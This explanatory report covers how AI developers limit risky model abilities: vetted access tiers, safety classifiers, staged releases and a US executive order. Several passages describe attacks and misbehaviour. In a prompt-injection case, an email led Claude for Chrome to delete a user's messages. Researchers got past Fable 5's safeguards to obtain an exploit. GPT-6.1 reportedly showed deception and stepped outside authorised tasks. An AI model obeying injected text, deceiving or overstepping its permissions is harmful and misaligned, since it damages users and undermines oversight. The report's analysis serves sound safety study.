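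Narrower permissions limit the harm even when every other safeguard fails. In Presence, a product OpenAI sells to companies, each agent starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing problems. OpenAI says the agent receives only the information and system access it needs for that job, and the company using it decides when it must ask for approval. A prompt injection against a billing agent might then expose billing records, but not the company's legal correspondence. With ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks, administrators can limit browsing and connected tools and authorise particular sensitive actions in advance, according to SiliconANGLE.

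Someone has to set these limits and update them when the job changes. The agent will also miss anything that depends on information outside them. The dot that found the forgotten invoice had to notice that a piece of work had not been billed, and an agent that could see only the accounts might not have known about the work. Ortiz, a long-standing sceptic of agents, became enthusiastic after a dot began sending useful observations without being asked. Such observations depend on broad read access, so users who want them will have to rely mostly on limits to what the agent can send, spend and delete.

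## Restricting the riskiest abilities to vetted users

Narrow permissions protect the person an agent works for, but they don't stop a user who wants the model's help with an attack. Refusing everyone this help also denies it to the people who defend hospitals and banks. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, and they often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Developers have therefore started to release a model widely while limiting some of its abilities to users they have vetted.

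Developers can restrict abilities to vetted users only while the model stays on computers that they or their partners control. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises it, users reach the model through a controlled interface, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Developers lose this control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and users can also remove the safety training. The paper cites researchers who removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200 of computing.

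### One model, two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, at the same price. Fable 5's safety classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice.

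Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5 and, at launch, offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. It also planned to give a small number of biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still on, so vetted users would get only the abilities their work requires.

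Customers on Amazon's cloud get a harsher version of the same restriction. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a blocked request on Amazon Bedrock returns a refusal, and refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. AWS tells customers to plan for refusals as a main case. A service built without such a plan may fail on questions that Opus 4.8 would have answered in Anthropic's own app.

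The classifiers held up fairly well in tests before launch. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a bounty for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but none succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule such jailbreaks out, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

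### The safety margin

Some cybersecurity requests are plainly criminal, some are plainly harmless, and many fall in between. The table shows how Anthropic sorts them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
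| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

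Anthropic blocks much of the third category on purpose. It sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this zone the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but causes more false alarms. It also makes jailbreaks less useful, because a trick that gets a request only slightly past the classifier unlocks material in the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

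At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions must have been harmless, since attackers are rare. Suppose 100 sessions in 100,000 involve a real attack, and the classifiers flag 5,000 sessions, including all 100 attacks. Then 98% of the flagged sessions are false alarms. That may still be acceptable, because a false alarm usually just gives the user a somewhat weaker answer, while a missed attack could lead to the loss of a hospital's records.

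The average also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. Most people never ask a chatbot about malware or viruses, but at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. If biologists and security staff accounted for 4% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of those sessions and the overall rate could still be below 5%. A rate for each profession would be more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for Fable 5, which cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

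Complaints came immediately. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic's Dianne Penn admitted to being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, and expected the false alarms to decline. They probably increased at first, because when Fable 5 returned in July after a short withdrawal, it had a new classifier that Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

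### A restriction that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction on requests about building frontier AI models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, quotes the system card's description of it in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without notifying the user, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards.

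Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics reacted fiercely, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It now uses a classifier, as it does in the other restricted areas.

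A hidden restriction is harder to evade, because people who see that a classifier has blocked them can reword the request until it gets through. But secrecy also prevents honest users from telling a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Every AI researcher with a disappointing result then has a reason to suspect interference, including the great majority whose requests Anthropic never restricted.

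Making the restriction visible did not address every criticism. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. That objection still applies when users are told about the restriction.

### OpenAI's access levels

OpenAI relies more on checking the user. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in early 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes an expansion in April, after security companies complained that earlier models refused legitimate work. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. OpenAI listed the levels below in late 2026.

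| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models too, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | A newer specialised model |

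OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how an earlier version of these levels worked. The standard model refused to write an exploit for a published flaw when an unvetted user asked, but wrote it for a vetted user. It refused to try the exploit on a live website even for the vetted user, and only the specialised model did so.

The largest jump is between Blue and Red access. OpenAI tested how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. The test measures willingness more than skill. In another test, of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse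 than Sol, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter reports.

When OpenAI prepared to release its stronger Astra model in September, it again planned to let only a limited group use the model's full cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Blue users still get standard safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher who has passed every check will usually face the same refusals on those models as anyone else.

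To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key makes it much harder to steal a vetted account, which is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. Organisations go through a separate review of their security work and intended use. Approved users must switch Daybreak on before it takes effect, and they may not resell it or build it into a product for their customers.

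Some people who qualify don't get access or later lose it. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it withdraws access from individuals whose paid plan or security settings lapse. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported losing access in July over a lapsed plan, buying a new one, and then getting only repeated requests to try again. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported failing verification despite passing the identity check. A reply said the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now gives some people another attempt, but its support staff can't override or explain a decision.

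In August several approved users reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had lost their Blue access. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it removed accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process, and told the people affected to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. The total could be much higher. A security team that depends on such a programme needs a second tool in case it loses access.

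### Checking the request, the person or the payment

| What the developer checks | What it catches | What it misses | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Open requests for dangerous help, whoever sends them | New jailbreaks, and attacks split into harmless-looking steps | Defenders who need the same help as attackers |
| The person | Strangers, and people unwilling to identify themselves | Insiders, stolen accounts and convincing front companies | Honest people without the right documents, employer or country |
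| The payment | Casual misuse, and bulk misuse by people short of money | Well-funded attackers and stolen cards | People who can't afford the fee |

A classifier that sees only the text of a request can't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal hacker. Anthropic makes the same point about high-risk dual-use work, where legitimate and malicious uses differ in who is doing the work and with what authority. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit, and 950 of them are defenders. The classifier must allow all of the requests or none. An identity check that admits 80% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers would give access to 760 defenders and five attackers.

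Five may be few enough for fraud or ordinary hacking, but not for misuse that needs only one capable person, so the developer also has to check what its approved users ask for. OpenAI does this, and some of its safeguards apply even with Red access. In its application form for organisations, OpenAI says that the identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Vetting users also does not prevent a model with fewer refusals from damaging systems through its own mistakes while working for an honest user. OpenAI therefore urges vetted Codex users to have Auto-review check risky actions and to run security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

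Payment is the weakest of these checks against a determined attacker, as many banned Claude accounts used stolen credit cards. Neither company relies on it here. Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5, and OpenAI says a contract or purchase does not guarantee Daybreak access. Requiring individuals to have a paid plan adds a billing record to the identity check, but it also excludes some students and volunteers who maintain free software.

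### Time for defenders

The best argument for restriction is that it lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and was still working with others to repair them in August. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started looking for those flaws too.

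Vetted users' head start has to be long enough to write fixes and install them. Anthropic found that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Once attackers have a model that good, an organisation that takes a month to install updates is exposed for nearly the whole month.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders work. At a hypothetical rate of 15% of the remaining flaws each month, they would repair 39% within three months, 62% within six and 86% within a year. A temporary restriction can therefore be worthwhile, but vetting too few people would slow the repairs, because the monthly rate depends on how many defenders have the tools.

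### Who gets left out

Critics reply that a few companies are deciding who may use a technology that everyone will need. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent their tools from a handful of firms and can't inspect or adapt them. It argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that restrictions need strong evidence of harm. In August 2025 it could still claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that is hard to maintain after the thefts and exploits of 2026. Its worry about dependence is more pressing now that a researcher can lose a working tool because of a fault in someone else's software.

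Restriction can also push away the people it is meant to serve. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, which they can run on their own computers. It is unclear how many have left. A developer can't see what researchers do after they leave its models, so an overly strict classifier can leave the developer knowing less about how people use AI for hacking.

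Countries outside the United States complain that American organisations get access before they do. In June, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 that month, American organisations got it first, while the company was still discussing its international partners with the government. Defenders elsewhere still benefit when an American firm fixes a flaw in Chrome or Windows, because everyone gets the update. But those fixes don't protect software that only their own country uses, such as a national tax system, and people with access to Mythos 5 may never examine it.

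OpenAI has made some of these arguments itself. Its researcher Fouad Matin said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, and in June the company said that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default". But any vetting programme, including OpenAI's own, picks winners to some extent.

### When open models can do the same

If anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, restricting Mythos 5 mostly inconveniences honest people. The restriction is therefore worth having only while open models are worse at hacking.

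Other public models had already caught up on routine work by June. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws and produced the same exploit, and even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk that was absent from other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and Stamos works for an AI security company, but anyone with access to the models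 can repeat Anthropic's comparison.

These results don't show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos 5, because weaker models could also find these flaws and the restriction is meant for flaws they can't find. To measure the gap in advanced work, a tester would have to give both models the hardest tasks, with Kimi's refusals removed, and repeat the comparison for each new open model. A result from June can't establish the size of the gap in December, since open models have had nearly six months to improve. The critics are right about routine flaw-finding, but their comparison doesn't show how long restricting the most advanced work will be useful.

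Under Anthropic's rules, Fable 5 is supposed to block the search for flaws only where other widely available models would fail, so the public should get more of its abilities as rivals improve. But the classifier Anthropic added in June blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, even though every model the company tested could write the exploit in question. Anthropic trained that classifier while the US government was barring foreigners from using the model, which suggests that political pressure can keep a restriction in place after its technical justification is gone.

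### Public bodies as gatekeepers

Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide who gets access. They propose three tiers. Anyone could use small models for learning, even anonymously. Users of more capable models for research and business would have to register, with checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, for vetted purposes and with full records of use. An international standards body could publish the criteria, which might give smaller countries more say.

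The scheme sorts whole models, unlike the split between Fable and Mythos, which holds back particular abilities. A model goes in the highest tier it reaches on any one measure, such as how long it can act by itself. Fable 5 can work unsupervised for days, so it would probably land in the top tier, and people who now use it to write reports or plan a budget would lose it. Public control wouldn't necessarily widen access either, as the government's customer list in June showed. But it could give rejected applicants an explanation and someone with the power to reverse the decision, which OpenAI's support staff can't provide.

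## Releasing in stages

Besides vetting users who want access to the model's riskiest abilities, a developer has to decide how quickly to release the model to everyone else. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to larger and larger groups and decides after each one whether to continue, whereas a gradual rollout without those decisions only manages server load.

### The stages in order

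The table shows a cautious sequence for a model that will eventually reach everyone.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Deception, overstepping of permissions, and faults that staff notice in daily work | A failed safety test, or a serious fault that nobody can explain |
| Outside testers | Jailbreaks and dangerous abilities that staff missed | A jailbreak that works on many kinds of request and has no fix |
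| Small live group | What people really ask for, and how often safeguards block honest work | Any serious harm, or failures far above the rate that tests predicted |
| Paying users | Rarer harms, and misuse by strangers | Several similar reports of harm, or more misuse than staff can investigate |
| Free users | Effects on teenagers and people in crisis, and misuse in bulk | Harm to these groups that the safeguards don't prevent |
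| Partner products | Faults caused by another company's data, settings or instructions | Partners that can't report problems shouldn't get the model |

A release is easiest to stop during internal use, because nobody outside the company relies on the model yet. But staff are poor substitutes for the public, since they know the model's weaknesses and none of them are young teenagers. Outside testers have skills that staff lack, but they are usually looking for particular problems in a limited time. The users in the small live group are the first to use the model for their own purposes.

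Paying users come before free users because there are far fewer of them and the developer has a billing record for each. But subscribers also include fewer teenagers, so a month with few problems among subscribers is weak evidence of how the model will treat a 15-year-old. Partners come last because the developer sees least of what happens in their products. In practice, developers often don't wait to release to partners. For example, Amazon's customers could buy Claude Fable 5 in the month it launched.

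The developer should write down its stopping conditions before each stage begins, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. To do that, it has to know what to look for, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Written conditions can also become weaker. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes one developer that had promised not to release a model externally if tests showed "high" risk. The later version of its framework allows release if the developer has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The developer disclosed the change, and the new rule is defensible because safeguards reduce risk. But someone now has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough,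 possibly a week before the planned launch, whereas the old rule would have blocked the release.

### From GPT-2 to hosted models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after it found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called this staged release. Each stage gave everyone a more capable model, and OpenAI could not withdraw any of them because people had downloaded the weights.

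Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later set out a range of options between fully closed and fully open models in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). For example, a developer can keep a model on its own computers and let people use it through a website or from their own software. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) applies the idea to open video generators. Before publishing the weights, developers could run a beta test or let customers customise the model on the developer's servers, and fix the problems that appear.

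Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* treats staging as a normal part of planning a release. It recommends that developers decide how to stage rollouts and when not to release a model at all, and that they return to the guidance at each phase. A major update, such as adding video or a connection to live databases, is a reason to repeat the process. This matters for hosted models because a developer can greatly change what a model does after the public already has access to it.

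Open weights limit what staging can achieve. Developers can't see how people use a model after publishing its weights, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which cites a scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can still stage everything up to publication, but publication is one irreversible step, so Tse and colleagues want the tests before it to have stricter limits.

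### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a new model causes a particular serious harm to one user in 100,000 during a trial. By the rule of three, applied to people instead of prompts, the trial needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of at least one case. A trial on 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 12 million people and about 120 cases.

The developer still has to find out about them. If users report only 1% of cases, the 120 cases lead to about one report.

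| Users in the trial | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 12 million | 120 | almost 100% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 30 million | 300 | almost 100% | 3 | 95% |
| 1.2 billion | 12,000 | almost 100% | 120 | almost 100% |

A single report is easy to overlook among thousands of ordinary complaints. If staff investigate only after three similar reports, the trial needs about 63 million users to have a 95% chance of prompting an investigation. If users reported 10% of cases instead of 1%, 6.3 million users would be enough, and fewer people would be exposed to the harm.

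Harms that also happen without AI are harder to detect. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have suffered the same harm during the trial anyway. That is 12,000 cases among 12 million users. Chance typically moves that total by about 110 in either direction, so the 120 extra cases would barely stand out even if the developer knew about every case.

These figures apply only if the developer picks the trial users at random. Volunteers tend to be more experienced and forgiving than other users. The length of the trial also matters, because a two-week trial can reveal a dangerous answer about medicines but will probably miss an emotional dependence that takes months to develop.

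### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic released its browser extension unusually slowly. The extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the accounts the user is logged in to, so a malicious page can try to take control of Claude by prompt injection. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan.

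Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded against an experimental autonomous mode 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages needed deleting for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. In the normal mode, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as purchases.

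Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a tool without complete protection could be a good idea. Anthropic went ahead on the grounds that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of real browsing and that attackers keep inventing new methods. It looked for testers without safety-critical or sensitive setups, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the pilot would reveal little about attacks on the accounts most valuable to attackers.

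Anthropic changed its test as the release went on:

| Date | Who could use the extension | Test | Attacks that succeeded, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 test cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment | 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2026, about a year after the pilot | All paying subscribers, with more autonomy for Claude | Stronger attacks from professional testers | None for Opus 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

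The fall from 11.2% to 1.4% therefore doesn't measure the improvement. The November test alone gives a fairer comparison, because Anthropic tried old and new safeguards on the same models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 10.8% of the time with the safeguards from the original launch and 1.9% with the new ones. Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". In December it opened the extension to everyone with a paid plan, as Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users* reported. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* gives the date as December 18.

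The 1.4% rate in November was low partly because the attacks were weak. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, on the later, harder test, attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The people who joined that winter were much less safe against a skilled attacker than the 1.4% figure suggested. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcements whether any of them were harmed.

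By the time of general availability, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. The stronger attacks sometimes succeeded against Fable 5, though Anthropic says only in low-severity scenarios.

The last stage let Claude act without asking for approval each time, with a safety classifier checking each action first. It didn't extend access to more users, since paying subscribers had been able to use the extension from December and free users still can't.

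Anthropic trains Claude on attacks found by its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It doesn't say how many came from each source. If most came from the automated attackers and outside testers, the pilot was less necessary than Anthropic expected.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages partly because the US government asked it to limit the model to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

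The GPT-5.6 preview began on June 26, 2026, with around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. The broad release came 13 days later, on July 9.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explains that the company wanted to learn whether honest users could still work efficiently with GPT-5.6's new safeguards, which could pause a reply while a larger model reviewed the conversation. A preview with trusted companies suits that purpose, but it is much less useful for finding misuse, because the selection excludes almost everyone who would attempt it. To find misuse, OpenAI relied on outside testers, who kept working during the preview, and on an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of processor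 time.

The partners used the model through Codex and their own software, not ChatGPT. The preview therefore couldn't show how GPT-5.6 Luna would respond to teenagers or people in distress, although Luna became the default for free users in August.

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

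This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, even at a company under heavy competitive pressure. It is harder to tell how strict the standard is, because outsiders don't know how far GPT-6.1 fell short or how close GPT-6.2 came to failing.

The October release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna was barely staged, since free users began getting Luna only a day after subscribers began getting Sol. A day is long enough to notice a crash, but not to detect a rare harm. With more than 50 million subscribers, a harm that struck one in 100,000 would eventually affect about 500 of them. Most of those 500 would not have encountered it in the first day, and few of those who had would have reported it.

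A longer gap would have helped less than it seems, because subscribers got Sol and free users got Luna. OpenAI could learn about Luna's problems from Sol only if the two models shared them. They did share some, including worse scores on the under-18 tests, but OpenAI knew this before the launch. To use subscribers as a trial for free users, OpenAI would have had to give some subscribers Luna.

### The government's 30 days

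On June 2, 2026, a few weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that adds a possible stage to the sequence. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes this as voluntary and rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

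The 30 days end when partners get the model, so the public's wait can be longer in practice, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. With a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's, the public would wait up to 43 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review. Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* attributes the cut to fears of losing ground to China.

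Some critics think the scheme is compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime, citing the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of Fable 5 that month. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls it voluntary "in name only". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports a fear in the industry that the scheme will later become formally compulsory.

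Others think the order is too weak. Just Security argues that a voluntary scheme can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound", such as a reckless company or one that an adversary controls. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also describes the order as timid.

Both criticisms can be right. OpenAI disliked the limits on GPT-5.6 but accepted them, which suggests that large American companies find it hard to refuse such requests. Refusing may be easy for a small developer with no government contracts, and a foreign developer can ignore the request. The scheme would then delay the companies that already test most carefully without covering some of the less careful ones.

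This is difficult to check because the administration has kept the details secret. It finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported the same and added that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. Those developers may have less to comply with, since Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett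 (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. But the exemption could let developers release an open model without vetting, and nobody can reverse such a release.

It is also unclear how much defenders can do with the time. Ferren argues that flaws are often easy to find, but that school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare releasing a model to everyone at once with giving it to defenders first while attackers stay one generation behind. In its simulations, the better choice depends on the gap between the two sides' models, not on how capable the new model is. A head start is therefore most useful when the new model is much more capable than the one before it.

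The order covers only cybersecurity. A model could pass the government's tests and still give teenagers bad advice, so the later stages remain necessary for other risks.

### Learning from users or testing on them

OpenAI has argued since at least 2023 that it can't predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so it has to learn from real use. It also argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt. This approach is called iterative deployment. Critics reply that users suffer the harms the developer learns from, often without knowing that they are taking part, and that competition shortens the stages until the developer has no time to learn from them.

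OpenAI is right that laboratory tests miss problems. Its simulation of real conversations predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and only live traffic revealed that the rate was about 20 times higher. But a very small trial would have revealed a rate that high. This is a good reason to let some people use a model early, but a much weaker reason to expand access to a billion people the next day.

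Much of the disagreement between OpenAI and its critics depends on whether staged release is compared with a sudden launch or with more testing beforehand. In the earlier example, a 1% trial harms about 120 people, while a full launch harms about 12,000. If the trial leads to a fix, it spares nearly all of the others, so staging is clearly better than releasing to everyone at once, and this is where OpenAI's argument is strongest. But if another month of laboratory work would have found the same fault, the 120 were harmed unnecessarily, and the critics have their strongest argument.

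A developer could measure how often that happens. It could list the serious faults that users found in an old model, then give that model to a testing team that doesn't know about them, with a month and a normal budget. If the team found 80 out of 100 faults, most of the risk to users was avoidable, but if it found only 10, OpenAI's argument would be much stronger. The team would have to use only methods that existed when the model launched, since the Claude for Chrome results show how much attacks can improve in a year.

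The examples here don't establish whether competition shortens the stages, as critics claim. They range from one day for GPT-6 to about a year for Claude for Chrome, but a browser agent and a chatbot update carry different risks. Testing the claim would require developers to publish how long each stage lasted, its stopping conditions and whether anyone waived them. If stages became shorter whenever a rival launched a model, while the risks stayed about the same, the critics would have a strong case. GPT-6.1, whose launch the developer stopped after its own tests, is one example against the claim, and a few more like it would weaken the claim considerably.

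A developer would get the most direct evidence by choosing early users at random and comparing them with similar people still using the old model, counting benefits as well as harms. Developers already compare product versions this way to see which one people use more. To learn about safety, they would have to track outcomes such as reports of harm and keep the comparison group on the old model for weeks.

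## Choosing what is switched on by default

After choosing who gets a model and when, a developer has to choose which features are on by default. People who never open the settings menu usually outnumber those who do, so these defaults can determine whether an assistant reads millions of inboxes or learns from millions of conversations.

Most research on defaults predates chatbots. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, more than half of whom came from a single dataset. Each dataset compared opt-in, where people get something only if they ask for it, with opt-out, where they get it unless they refuse. When people made a yes-or-no choice, opt-out raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. If 20% of users would turn on a feature themselves, an effect of that size would raise the share who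 have it to 47% under opt-out, more than doubling the number of people exposed to its failures and benefits.

The effect of defaults varies widely. It was positive in 46 datasets and not significant in ten, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. The effect was stronger in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. It was also stronger where people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Both perceptions apply to an assistant that appears in a familiar program, because the software company seems to be recommending it and removing it can feel like a loss.

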